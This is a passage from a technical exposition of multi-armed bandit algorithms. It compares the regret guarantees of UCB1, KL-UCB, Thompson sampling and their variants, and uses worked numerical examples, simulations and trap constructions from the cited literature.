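$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\,[\ln p-\ln q]+(1-p)\,[\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ measures how fast results from an arm with success probability $p$ provide evidence against the hypothesis that the probability is $q$. On average, each play adds $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ to the log odds of $p$ over $q$.

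The logarithm of $T$ comes from the number of plays needed to rule out the possibility that the worse arm is actually the best. Suppose the arms succeed with probability 0.20 and 0.25. Before giving up on the worse arm, the player has to rule out a success rate slightly above 0.25. If the arm had that rate, the chance that $n$ plays would still resemble those of an arm with rate 0.20 would be roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A player misled in this way would lose reward in nearly all of the $T$ rounds, so the chance of being misled has to be about $1/T$, which requires about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ plays.

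The regret is the number of plays of the worse arm times the loss on each. For 0.20 and 0.25 the divergence is 0.0070, so the player needs about $143\ln T$ plays of the worse arm, each of which loses 0.05. The regret is therefore about $7.1\ln T$, or 66 when $T$ is 10,000. For 0.8 and 0.9 the divergence is 0.044, and the regret is about $2.25\ln T$, or 21 at the same $T$. Each mistake loses half as much with the first pair, but it takes over six times as many plays to tell the arms apart.

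The theorem describes only what happens as $T$ goes to infinity, so these figures are not minimums at $T=10{,}000$. At $T=100$ the formula for the first pair gives 33, although a player who chose the worse arm every time would have a regret of only 5. Even at $T=1{,}000$ it gives 49, against a maximum regret of 50.

### Why an optimist stops playing a bad arm

UCB1 adds $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ to the average reward of an arm with $n$ plays. Auer and colleagues bound the number of times the player can choose an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best. For that arm to have the highest score, at least one of these has to be true:

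- The best arm has been so unlucky that its score is below its true mean.
- The bad arm has been so lucky that its average exceeds its true mean by more than its uncertainty term.
- The bad arm's uncertainty term is more than $\Delta/2$.

If all three were false, the bad arm's score would be below the best arm's mean, and the best arm's score would be above it.

For any given number of plays, bad luck or good luck on this scale has probability at most $t^{-4}$. The player's own choices determine the number of plays, so the proof adds up the probabilities for every possible pair of counts. There are at most $t^2$ pairs, which gives a total of $2t^{-2}$ in round $t$ and $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, over all rounds together. Luck therefore accounts for only a few plays of the bad arm, however long the game. The remaining possibility, a wide uncertainty term, disappears once the player has pulled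 the bad arm $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. So

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\le\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

This bound grows at the right rate, but its constant is large. With arms that succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, it allows about 7,400 plays of the worse arm, whereas the Lai–Robbins formula gives 207. With probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it doesn't yet guarantee anything.

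*The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) removed the excess, part of which came from an uncertainty term that was wider than necessary. With a term close to $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n)}$, Garivier and Cappé proved a leading constant of $1/(2\Delta^2)$, which lowers the count from $800\ln T$ to $50\ln T$ for success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The rest of the excess came from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which allows for rewards as variable as those of an arm that succeeds half the time. An arm that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has less variable rewards, so its success probability can be estimated more precisely from the same number of trials.

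Their rule, KL-UCB, uses the divergence itself. An arm's score is the largest $q$ that satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\theta,q)\le\ln t+c\ln\ln t,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the arm's success rate so far. (The proof uses $c=3$, but Garivier and Cappé recommend $c=0$ in practice.) Take an arm with 80 successes in 100 plays after 10,000 rounds. UCB1 gives it a score of 1.23, the narrower term gives 1.01, and KL-UCB with $c=0$ gives 0.93. An optimist using KL-UCB would already prefer an arm with a score of 0.95, while one using either of the other formulas would not. For arms that succeed or fail, KL-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins constant, $22.5\ln T$ plays in this example. In 50,000 simulated runs with these two arms, it played the worse one noticeably less often than that over horizons of up to 20,000 rounds, which again shows how little the asymptotic formula says about short games.

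### The neglected best arm

The proof for UCB1 hardly depends on how often the player has tried the best arm, because a neglected arm has a large uncertainty term and so a high score. Thompson sampling lacks this safeguard. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Agrawal and Goyal (2011) point out that if the player has tried the best arm only a few times, they may keep choosing a bad arm with substantial probability, even after thousands of plays of it. Suppose the worse arm is known to succeed 80 per cent of the time and the better one is untried. The untried arm's draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so there is about an 80 per cent chance that it falls below the worse arm's draw and the player chooses the worse arm.

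An unlucky start is worse. If the better arm, whose true success rate is 90 per cent, fails in its first two plays, its posterior is Beta(1, 3). A draw from this posterior exceeds 0.8 with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, so the player will choose the worse arm 124 times on average before trying the better one again. Any proof that Thompson sampling learns quickly has to show that waits like this are rare enough.

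In this example they are, because a run of $j$ failures at the start has probability $0.1^j$ and leads to an average wait of about $5^{j+1}$ rounds. The product is $5\times(1/2)^j$, so each extra failure halves the contribution to the expected wait, and the sum over all $j$ is finite and doesn't grow with $T$. Agrawal and Goyal carried out the much more delicate calculation for every possible record of successes and failures. For two arms, they showed that regret is at most of order $\ln T/\Delta+1/\Delta^3$. This was the first logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling, 78 years after Thompson proposed it, though it did not yet have the best constant.

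Kaufmann and colleagues reached the Lai–Robbins constant in July 2012. The usual proof for optimists treats an underestimate of the best arm as a rare accident, but under Thompson sampling the best arm's draw is below its true mean about half the time. They therefore compared the draw with a lower threshold, $\theta^*-\sqrt{6\ln t/n}$, where $n$ is the number of plays of the best arm. That threshold is close to $\theta^*$ only if $n$ is large, so they also had to prove that for some $b$ between 0 and 1,

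$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr\left(N_{*}(t)\le t^{\,b}\right)<\infty,$$

where $N_*(t)$ counts plays of the best arm. In other words, the expected number of rounds in which the player has tried the best arm fewer than $t^b$ times is finite.

They show that the player is unlikely to have tried the best arm at most $t^b$ times by round $t$. If that happened, there would have to be a gap of roughly $t^{1-b}$ rounds without it. With two arms, the player spends that whole gap on the worse one, and soon its draws stay close to its true mean. The best arm's posterior doesn't change during the gap, so each round gives it an independent chance of a high draw. The probability that it never gets one falls quickly as the gap gets longer.

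Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, gave a shorter proof of the same constant. Let $y$ be a level between the means of the bad arm and the best arm, and let $p$ be the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds $y$. In rounds when the bad arm's draw is below $y$, the player chooses it at most $(1-p)/p$ times as often as the best arm. To see why, suppose the bad arm's draw is below $y$ but is the highest among all arms except the best. If the best arm's draw is above $y$, which has probability $p$, the player chooses the best arm. The player can choose the bad arm only if the best arm's draw is also below $y$, which has probability $1-p$. Each play of the best arm tends to raise $p$, and the ratio eventually shrinks exponentially, so the total number of these mistakes is bounded. The bad arm's other plays are the roughly $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$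 needed before its draws reliably stay below $y$.

These bounds are frequentist, so they hold for any fixed success probabilities. The algorithm uses a uniform prior, but the proofs don't assume that the probabilities were drawn from it. Agrawal and Goyal also extended the method to any rewards between 0 and 1. After a reward of 0.7, for example, the player tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, then records a success for heads or a failure for tails.

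### How greed and pessimism get stuck

Suppose a greedy player, who always picks the arm with the highest average so far, has tried each of the same two arms once. Their success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the probability that the better arm failed and the worse arm succeeded is $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. In that case the player never tries the better arm again, because its average is 0 and the worse arm's average, which includes a success, always stays above 0. This possibility alone adds $0.08\times0.1=0.008$ to expected regret in every later round, or about 80 after 10,000 rounds and 8,000 after a million, compared with 21 and 31 from the Lai–Robbins formula.

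A pessimist gets stuck more easily. Suppose they subtract $2/\sqrt n$ from each average, a smaller adjustment than UCB1's from the eighth round on. An early failure of the better arm traps them just as it traps the greedy player, but they can also get stuck after early successes. If both arms succeed at first, which has probability 0.72, both score $1-2=-1$ and the player breaks the tie at random. The chosen arm then scores more than $-1$ even if it fails, since $0.5-1.41=-0.91$, and the player keeps playing it whatever happens. Over all four possible starts, the probability of playing the worse arm for ever is 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 that comes from picking an arm at random and keeping it.

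More data at the start doesn't prevent this. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of customers who each read all earlier reviews and then choose between two products. Each customer wants the best product for themselves and doesn't experiment to help later customers. Suppose each product starts with $N$ reviews and the gap in quality is less than about $1/\sqrt N$. They proved that the probability of *no* customer choosing the better product is then at least of order $1/\sqrt N$, both for greedy customers and for pessimists of any strength. This shrinks much more slowly as $N$ grows than the chance that every initial review of a 90 per cent product is bad, which is $0.1^N$.

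Mild optimism fails too. The optimist in the three-arm example at the start kept $k=2$. With that width, two early failures give the better arm an upper bound of 0.64, and the worse arm's upper bound will probably never fall that low. If the width is fixed, the chance of getting stuck on the worse arm doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, so regret is still proportional to $T$. But that chance falls exponentially with the *square* of the width, so the squared width has to grow with $\ln T$ to bring the chance down to about $1/T$. This is why UCB1 has a logarithm under the square root. After the same two failures, a player using UCB1 returns to the better arm within about a dozen rounds if the worse arm performs as expected.

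If only a fraction $q$ of the customers are this optimistic, regret is still logarithmic because everyone else learns from the optimists' reviews, but it is roughly $1/q$ times as large.

Adding some random choices is less effective. Auer and colleagues note that regret under epsilon-greedy also grows in proportion to $T$, because the player keeps testing bad arms at the same rate. They proved that regret grows at most logarithmically if the exploration rate falls as $1/t$, but the player then needs to know a lower bound on the gap between the two best arms.

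Greed does work when there are many more than $\sqrt T$ arms whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a player who abandons an unlucky arm can soon find another that is nearly as good. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), most other positive results for greed concern problems where the player sees new information before each choice and rewards depend linearly on that information, so the arms are not unrelated in the sense used here.

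### When the gap could be anything

The logarithmic bounds grow like $\ln T/\Delta$, which becomes enormous as the gap $\Delta$ approaches zero. Actual regret doesn't, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal arms loses little reward. For a given horizon, the worst gap is one just too small to detect. Telling two arms apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ plays, and with $K$ arms the player can give each only $T/K$ plays on average. A gap of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ can therefore go unnoticed throughout, and losing that much in most rounds adds up to a regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.03 and the regret is on the order of 316.

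No policy can beat order $\sqrt{KT}$ in its worst world. UCB1 and Thompson sampling with uniform priors come within a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of it; Agrawal and Goyal proved the bound for Thompson sampling in 2012, answering a question posed by Chapelle and Li. An optimistic rule called MOSS had already removed the extra factor. Its uncertainty term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\max\left\{0,\ \ln\frac{T}{Kn}\right\}},$$

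which falls to zero once an arm has had an equal share of the plays, $T/K$.

For Thompson sampling with normal priors, the worst-case regret is exactly of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. With many arms, at least one bad arm is likely to get a very high draw in any round. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *MOTS*, cut off any draw that exceeds the arm's average plus a MOSS-style term, and proved that this reduces the worst case to $\sqrt{KT}$. MOTS-J, a version that draws from a different distribution, also reaches the Lai–Robbins constant when rewards are normal. Both versions require the player to know the horizon in advance. The gain is modest, since $\sqrt{\ln K}$ is only 1.5 for ten arms and 2.6 for a thousand, and the constants these bounds omit could easily matter more.

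Minimalist Thompson sampling (MINTS), a recent variant, requires a prior only over which arm is best (Wang, 2026). To score an arm, the player considers every set of means in which that arm has the highest mean and finds the one that best fits the data. They then multiply the likelihood of the data under those means by the arm's prior probability. Finally, they rescale the scores to add up to 1 and choose an arm with those probabilities.

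Suppose each of two arms has had 50 plays, with normal rewards of variance 1, and their averages differ by 0.4. If the weaker arm is required to be at least as good as the other, the best fit makes the two means equal, and its likelihood is $e^{-2}$ times that of the unrestricted fit. MINTS therefore plays the weaker arm 12 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for ordinary Thompson sampling with a flat prior. Despite this extra exploration, Wang proved that MINTS reaches the Lai–Robbins constant for normal rewards on almost every run, because both probabilities fall at the same exponential rate as evidence builds up. The main advantage of MINTS is being able to use known relations between arms without a prior over all their means. It offers little when the set of options is very complex.

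| Rule | Regret in a fixed world | Order of worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, LCB, or UCB with fixed $k$ | proportional to $T$ | $T$ |
| UCB1 | $\ln T$, large constant | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ |
| KL-UCB++ (a later form of KL-UCB) | $\ln T$, best constant | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Thompson sampling, uniform priors | $\ln T$, best constant | at most $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ |
| Thompson sampling, normal priors | $\ln T$ | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ |
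| MOTS-J | $\ln T$, best constant for normal rewards | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| MINTS | $\ln T$, best constant for normal rewards | at most $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ |

### The experiments of 2011 and 2012

In theory, Thompson sampling and the best forms of optimism are nearly tied, but early experiments separated them more clearly. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated the two pairs of arms from the start of this section (0.20 and 0.25; 0.8 and 0.9) for 10,000 rounds and averaged the regret over 20,000 trials. Thompson sampling always had lower regret than KL-UCB. At long horizons it also beat Bayes-UCB, an optimistic rule that takes its upper bounds from the posterior. All three did much better than ordinary UCB, even early on.

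They also simulated 20,000 rounds with ten arms whose success rates were low, as in advertising: one arm at 0.10 and three each at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 173 for that many rounds. Over 50,000 trials, Thompson sampling had the lowest average regret of the rules they tested, and some rules averaged less than the formula's value.

The year before, Chapelle and Li had simulated problems with 10 or 100 arms, in which one arm succeeded half the time and the others succeeded either 2 or 10 percentage points less often. Regret under Thompson sampling grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate, before anyone had proved that it should. It was also lower than under UCB, for which they had chosen a tight confidence bound because they had found that others, including UCB1's, did worse.

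The difference was greater when results arrived late. In another simulation, the player chose among ten items for a million rounds, and now and then a new item replaced an old one. Chapelle and Li varied how many rounds passed between deliveries of feedback:

| Rounds between deliveries | Regret, UCB | Regret, Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
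| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

While waiting for feedback, the optimist has no reason to change their mind, so they repeat the same choice, good or bad. A player using Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw each time, which spreads the risk over several plausible items.

The advertising test mentioned earlier also had this kind of delay, because the model was updated only once an hour. Chapelle and Li also tried halving the standard deviation of the posterior before each draw, which reduces exploration. Regret fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.7 per cent, but halving the standard deviation again raised it to 4.5 per cent. The greedy choice did surprisingly well compared with choosing at random, and occasional random exploration barely improved on it. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of users and pages made even a greedy player try different advertisements.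 If so, the test is weak evidence of how well a greedy player would do with unrelated arms.

Chapelle and Li's news test used real clicks. For a week in June 2009, Yahoo showed some front-page visitors an article picked at random from a pool of about 20, which produced 34 million records. Because the articles were picked at random, they could use the records to estimate, without bias, how many clicks each rule would have earned. UCB did well when feedback came every 10 minutes, but its click rate dropped sharply with longer delays. With a 60-minute delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the alternatives.

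## Why does sampling from beliefs lead to exploration without built-in optimism?

The proofs for unrelated arms had to show that a player using Thompson sampling doesn't neglect the best arm for long. Russo and Van Roy found a much shorter argument, which also works when playing one arm reveals something about the others. Their argument bounds Bayesian regret, not regret in a fixed world, and assumes that the player's prior is correct.

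### The sampled arm and the best arm

Let $H_t$ be everything the player has seen before round $t$, $A^*$ the arm that is truly best, and $A_t$ the arm the player chooses in round $t$. Under Thompson sampling, $A^*$ and $A_t$ have the same distribution given $H_t$.

Now give every arm a score $U_t(a)$ that depends only on the history, such as an upper confidence bound. The scores are fixed once the history is known, so

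$$\mathbb{E}[U_t(A^*)\mid H_t]=\mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t)\mid H_t].$$

The expected regret of the round is the expected value of $\theta_{A^*}-\theta_{A_t}$. Subtracting $U_t(A^*)$ and adding $U_t(A_t)$ leaves it unchanged on average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{A^*}-\theta_{A_t}\mid H_t]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)\mid H_t]}_{\text{failure}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t)-\theta_{A_t}\mid H_t]}_{\text{width}}.$$

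The failure term can be positive only if the best arm's value might exceed its upper bound, which is rare when the bounds are well chosen. The width term measures how far the chosen arm's upper bound is above its true value, and playing an arm tends to shrink this gap. A player using Thompson sampling can therefore lose a lot only by playing arms they still know little about.

An optimist plays the arm $\bar A_t$ with the highest upper bound. Adding and subtracting $U_t(\bar A_t)$, and then using the fact that $U_t(\bar A_t)\ge U_t(A^*)$, gives

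$$\theta_{A^*}-\theta_{\bar A_t}\le\left[\theta_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)\right]+\left[U_t(\bar A_t)-\theta_{\bar A_t}\right].$$

The right-hand side has the same form. The optimist gets it by choosing the arm with the highest bound, and the Thompson sampler gets it because the chosen arm and the best arm have the same distribution. But the optimist has to commit to a particular $U_t$, and their regret depends on how good it is. Under Thompson sampling, the player never computes a $U_t$, and the formula holds for every possible one, so an analyst can pick the bounds that give the best guarantee.

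In a simple example, one arm is known to succeed 70 per cent of the time and the other is untried, with a uniform prior on its success rate. Their upper bounds are 0.7 and 1. The untried arm is better with probability 0.3, and when it is better its success rate averages 0.85, so the expected success rate of the better arm is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.745. Thompson sampling tries the new arm 30 per cent of the time, so its expected success rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. Its expected regret is therefore 0.105, the sum of a width term of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 and a failure term of 0.3 × (0.85 − 1) = −0.045.

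A greedy player keeps playing the known arm and has an expected regret of only 0.045. But the known arm's bound has no width, so the player learns nothing and has the same expected regret in every later round. The identity fails for this player because the expected upper bound is 0.7 at the arm they play and 0.79 at the best arm.

To bound regret over the whole game, Russo and Van Roy add up the widths. An arm's width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ plays, so its total over $n$ plays grows like $\sqrt n$. The sum over $K$ arms is largest when each gets $T/K$ plays, and is then of order $\sqrt{KT}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

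$$\text{BayesRegret}(T)\le 2\min\{K,T\}+4\sqrt{KT(2+6\ln T)}.$$

With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 9,600, barely below the 10,000 that a player could lose by always being wrong. After a million rounds it is about 117,000, or 12 per cent of the maximum. The bound is therefore much more useful for showing how regret grows than for estimating its size. It holds for any prior, even if the arms are related, whereas the theorem about making at most twice as many mistakes holds only for independent arms.

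### Arms that share a hidden parameter

The standard model of related arms is the linear bandit. Suppose a film service describes each film by $d$ numbers, such as its length, its age and how violent it is. If $a$ is the list of numbers for one film, a viewer's average enjoyment of it is

$$\langle a,\theta\rangle=a_1\theta_1+\dots+a_d\theta_d,$$

where $\theta$ is the viewer's unknown taste for each feature. Every film the viewer rates tells the service something about $\theta$, and so about films it has never recommended.

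If the prior and the noise are normal, the posterior for $\theta$ is normal too, with a mean vector $\hat\theta$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A player using Thompson sampling draws one $\tilde\theta$ from it and plays the arm with the highest $\langle a,\tilde\theta\rangle$. The draw covers all the arms together, so similar films get similar scores. An optimist plays the arm with the highest

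$$\langle a,\hat\theta\rangle+c\,\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a},$$

where the square root is the posterior standard deviation of that arm's average reward and $c$ sets the width.

Thompson sampling can be far easier to compute than an optimistic rule. Suppose the arms are all the plans that satisfy a set of linear constraints, such as budgets and capacities. After the draw, finding the best plan is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. Russo and Van Roy point out that the optimistic version is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

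They also show that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling in linear bandits is at most of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the width of the bounds, which must extend about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the mean, ignoring logarithms, to cover an unknown vector with $d$ components. The other comes from adding up the standard deviations of the arms played. Each play reduces the uncertainty in that arm's direction, and there are only $d$ independent directions, so the total is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$. The regret bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, $K$. For a service with a million films and ten features, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000 while $d$ is 10. No policy can do better than order $d\sqrt T$ on every set of arms, so only the logarithm could be improved.

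### Why one fixed world is harder

The identity relies on averaging over possible worlds. In a single fixed world, the best arm is not random, and the sampled arm's upper bound need not be as high, on average, as the best arm's. Low Bayesian regret only makes worlds with high regret improbable under the prior. If the prior is continuous, it guarantees nothing about any single world, because each world has probability zero.

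Linear UCB has no such problem. In any fixed world, its confidence bounds hold with high probability and its regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The older proofs for Thompson sampling were attempts to imitate this by showing that the draw is often optimistic, meaning that the best available reward under the draw is at least as high as the true best reward.

Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, explain the difficulty with two vectors. The error, $\theta-\hat\theta$, runs from the player's estimate to the truth, and the compensator, $\tilde\theta-\hat\theta$, runs from the estimate to the draw. The draw gives the best arm at least its true value when

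$$\langle A^*,\tilde\theta-\hat\theta\rangle\ge\langle A^*,\theta-\hat\theta\rangle.$$

In an unlucky case, the error can lie entirely along the direction of the best arm. The compensator points in a random direction, and in $d$ dimensions only about $1/\sqrt d$ of a random vector's length lies along any given line. With 100 dimensions that is about a tenth, so the draw will almost never make up for the error.

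Agrawal and Goyal, and later Abeille and Lazaric, solved this by multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by about $\sqrt d$ before each draw, which makes the draw optimistic with at least some fixed probability. This also adds randomness in every direction, including those the player already knows well, and raises the regret bound from order $d\sqrt T$ to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

Hamidi and Bayati show that much less widening is enough if the best arm keeps changing direction and the player's uncertainty isn't concentrated in a few directions. They ran a simulation with 50 components and 100 new arms in every round, widening the standard deviation fivefold when the uncertainty was evenly spread and by the full amount otherwise. The regret was much closer to ordinary Thompson sampling's than to the fully widened version's.

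### Traps

The widening matters beyond the proofs, because without it Thompson sampling can do very badly in particular worlds. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows this with a two-armed example. A safe arm gives an average reward of 0.5 in every possible world. The other arm gives 1 in the true world and 0.4 or less in each of the other $N-1$ worlds. The player starts by believing that all $N$ worlds are equally probable.

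A player who draws one of the false worlds plays the safe arm. Its result is equally probable in every world, so the posterior stays exactly as it was. Each round therefore gives the player a chance of only $1/N$ of drawing the true world and trying the better arm. Zhang's lower bound on regret is

$$0.5\,T\left(1-\frac1N\right)^T.$$

With a million worlds and a million rounds, that is about 184,000 out of a possible 500,000. The player eventually escapes, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ only while $T$ is at most about $N$. An optimist would try the better arm in the first round because it could pay 1.

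This doesn't contradict the Bayesian bound. The safe arm is better in all the other worlds, and the player expects to be in one of those. If a single play of the other arm is enough to show which arm is better, the bad world adds only about half a unit to Bayesian regret, since its average loss of roughly $N/2$ has a weight of $1/N$.

Hamidi and Bayati's traps are for linear bandits with a mistaken prior or noise level. In one of them, the player believes that the components of $\theta$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but their true mean is higher. Suppose there are 300 components with a true mean of 1, and three arms:

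- The null arm always has an average reward of 0.
- The decoy adds up the first 100 components, divides by 10 and reverses the sign, so its value is about −10.
- The best arm adds up the last 200 components, subtracts the first 100 and divides by 10, so its value is about 10.

A quarter of the time, the player starts with the decoy and gets a reward of about −10. They expected 0 and assume that the noise also has variance 1, so they move their estimate halfway, to −5. The best arm depends on the same 100 components, so its estimate also falls to −5, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The chance that a draw for the best arm is above 0 is about 0.0008. The null arm gives no information about $\theta$, so the player keeps choosing it for about 1,300 rounds on average before trying anything else. With 1,200 components instead of 300 (and a divisor of 20), the wait is about eight billion rounds.

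The prior is badly wrong here. A result of −10 from the decoy is about seven standard deviations from what the player expected under that prior, and a careful statistician would start to doubt the model. Thompson sampling includes no such check. Linear UCB would not need one, because its bounds are wide enough to keep the best arm under consideration.

The player can also get stuck when the data are better than the player expects. In Hamidi and Bayati's other example, the components come in pairs. The player measures each component once, then remeasures the one in each pair with the higher draw. The player assumes that the measurements are as variable as the components, but they are exact.

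Because the player expects noise, they estimate each component at half its first result. If a second result is identical, the estimate becomes two thirds of that result. Components measured twice tend to be high, so the estimates are too high overall. If the noise were as large as the player assumed, high first results would be due as much to luck as to the components, and the second results would not create this bias.

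The bias in each pair is small, but the biases add up in an arm that subtracts all the components, so that arm looks much worse than it is. For the rest of the game, the player chooses between this arm and the null arm. With probability at least 8 per cent, the undervalued arm is the better one and the player still keeps choosing the null arm for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of components.

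### When every draw is informative

All these traps contain an arm that the player can choose repeatedly without learning anything useful. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, rule out such arms by assuming that the arms fill a rounded region around the origin, such as a ball. They prove that unmodified Thompson sampling then has regret of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$ in any fixed world. This was the first proof that Thompson sampling could match the best possible dependence on $d$ in a linear bandit with nontrivial structure.

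The shape matters because, on a rounded surface, a change in the direction of the draw always changes the arm, and a small change in the draw changes the arm only slightly. These small changes in the arm sacrifice little reward and still provide information. At a sharp corner, by contrast, many different values of $\theta$ make the same arm best, so the draw can vary without changing the choice. On a flat face, a tiny change in the draw could make the choice jump from one end of the face to the other.

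A draw can reduce the player's uncertainty even if it isn't optimistic. On a ball, the information gained about a direction is, on average, at least roughly proportional to the player's remaining uncertainty about it. Abeille and colleagues use the usual proof for rounds where the probability of an optimistic draw is above a fixed threshold. For rounds where it is below, they show that the variation in the draws still reduces the uncertainty fast enough. The older proofs didn't account for what the player learns from draws that aren't optimistic, so they needed the widening.

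The theorem doesn't cover a finite set of arms, such as a catalogue of separate products, because such a set has no smooth boundary. Nobody yet knows exactly which sets of arms allow regret of order $d\sqrt T$ without widening.

In September 2026, Güçlü, Bose and Birge analysed Thompson sampling and optimism with the same argument in *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets*. Their arms are all the vectors of length 1, so the best arm $a^*$ points in the same direction as $\theta$. The regret from playing $a$ is exactly

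$$\frac{\|\theta\|}{2}\,\|a^*-a\|^2.$$

If $\theta$ also has length 1, an arm 10 degrees from the best one loses 0.015, and an arm 20 degrees from it loses 0.060. Halving the angle divides the loss by about four, so arms close to the best one lose little.

The player's information can be measured by a single number, $\Lambda$, the reciprocal of the total remaining uncertainty over all directions. Under both rules, $\Lambda$ grows by at least about $C/\Lambda$ per round on average, for some constant $C$. The less information the player has, the further it deviates from the arm that currently looks best, and the faster it learns. So $\Lambda^2$ grows by at least about $C$ per round, which means $\Lambda$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt t$.

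The squared error of the estimate and the squared size of the detours are both of order $1/\Lambda$, and hence $1/\sqrt t$, ignoring logarithms. Adding them over $T$ rounds gives regret of order $\sqrt T\ln T$. The theorem leaves the dependence on $d$ inside the constants. For the optimist, Güçlü and colleagues had to replace the usual ellipsoidal confidence region with a slightly larger box.

The argument doesn't rely on optimism, which motivated simulations of UCB with confidence regions too small to guarantee that the player is optimistic. One of these versions gained information and accumulated regret in much the same way as Thompson sampling, although its choices weren't random. At least on a sphere, optimism and randomness both seem to make the player move away from the favourite arm often enough, and in the directions the player knows least about.

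### Making Thompson sampling more optimistic

A sphere of arms is rare in practice, so several authors have modified the sampling step instead. May, Korda and colleagues (2012), in *Optimistic Bayesian Sampling in Contextual-Bandit Problems*, object that uncertainty about the leading arm makes Thompson sampling less likely to play it. Suppose one arm is known to succeed half the time. If a second arm is known to succeed 60 per cent of the time, Thompson sampling always plays the second arm. If the belief about the second arm is instead Beta(3, 2), which also has a mean of 0.60, Thompson sampling plays it only 69 per cent of the time, even though playing it would now provide information.

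To solve this, May and colleagues score each arm by its draw or its posterior mean, whichever is higher. The second arm then scores at least 0.60 and the player always chooses it. They proved that the player's total reward, divided by the best possible total, tends to 1 in the long run, as it does under ordinary Thompson sampling. Their version did better than ordinary Thompson sampling throughout their tests, which included simulated bandits and Yahoo's news records.

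But this doesn't get the player out of the traps. In Zhang's example, the better arm has a posterior mean of about 0.2, so raising its low draws to 0.2 still leaves them below the safe arm's 0.5.

*Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (2026), by Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, makes a similar change to the widened version. The random term added to each arm's estimated value can be negative, so they replace it with its absolute value, suitably scaled. Each arm's average bonus then equals its UCB bonus. The player can find the arm with the highest total of estimate and bonus by solving the problem twice, once with the random draw and once with its sign reversed, and taking the better answer.

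The change makes the proof almost as simple as the one for UCB, but the bound remains of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The player chooses an arm after seeing the draw, and so tends to pick arms with unusually large bonuses. Using the largest of several draws brings the rule closer to UCB. A moderate number of draws worked well in experiments, though Kitamura and colleagues have no regret bound for it.

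Zhang's repair, Feel-Good Thompson sampling, changes the beliefs themselves. In every round, the player multiplies the weight of each possible world by

$$e^{\lambda\min(b,\,v)},$$

where $v$ is the reward of the best arm in that world, $b$ is a cap and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Worlds with better opportunities gain weight even when the results say nothing in their favour.

In the trap, the true world has $v=1$ and the others have $v=0.5$. With a million worlds, a million rounds and $\lambda=1/\sqrt T=0.001$, the true world becomes as probable as all the others combined after about 28,000 rounds, even if the player has played only the safe arm. Ordinary Thompson sampling takes a million rounds on average to draw the true world for the first time.

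The same drift does harm when the optimism is mistaken, because the player keeps returning to an arm that has already done badly. So $\lambda$ has to be small, and Zhang's guarantees use a value that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The player also can no longer use the convenient formulas for the posterior and has to sample from it approximately, by simulation.

| Rule | Order of regret in a fixed linear bandit, ignoring logarithms |
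|---|---|
| Linear UCB | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Thompson sampling, rounded set of arms | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Thompson sampling, any set of arms | can be proportional to $T$ for a time exponential in $d$ |
| Widened Thompson sampling | at most $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Absolute-value version | at most $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Feel-Good Thompson sampling | $d\sqrt T$ |

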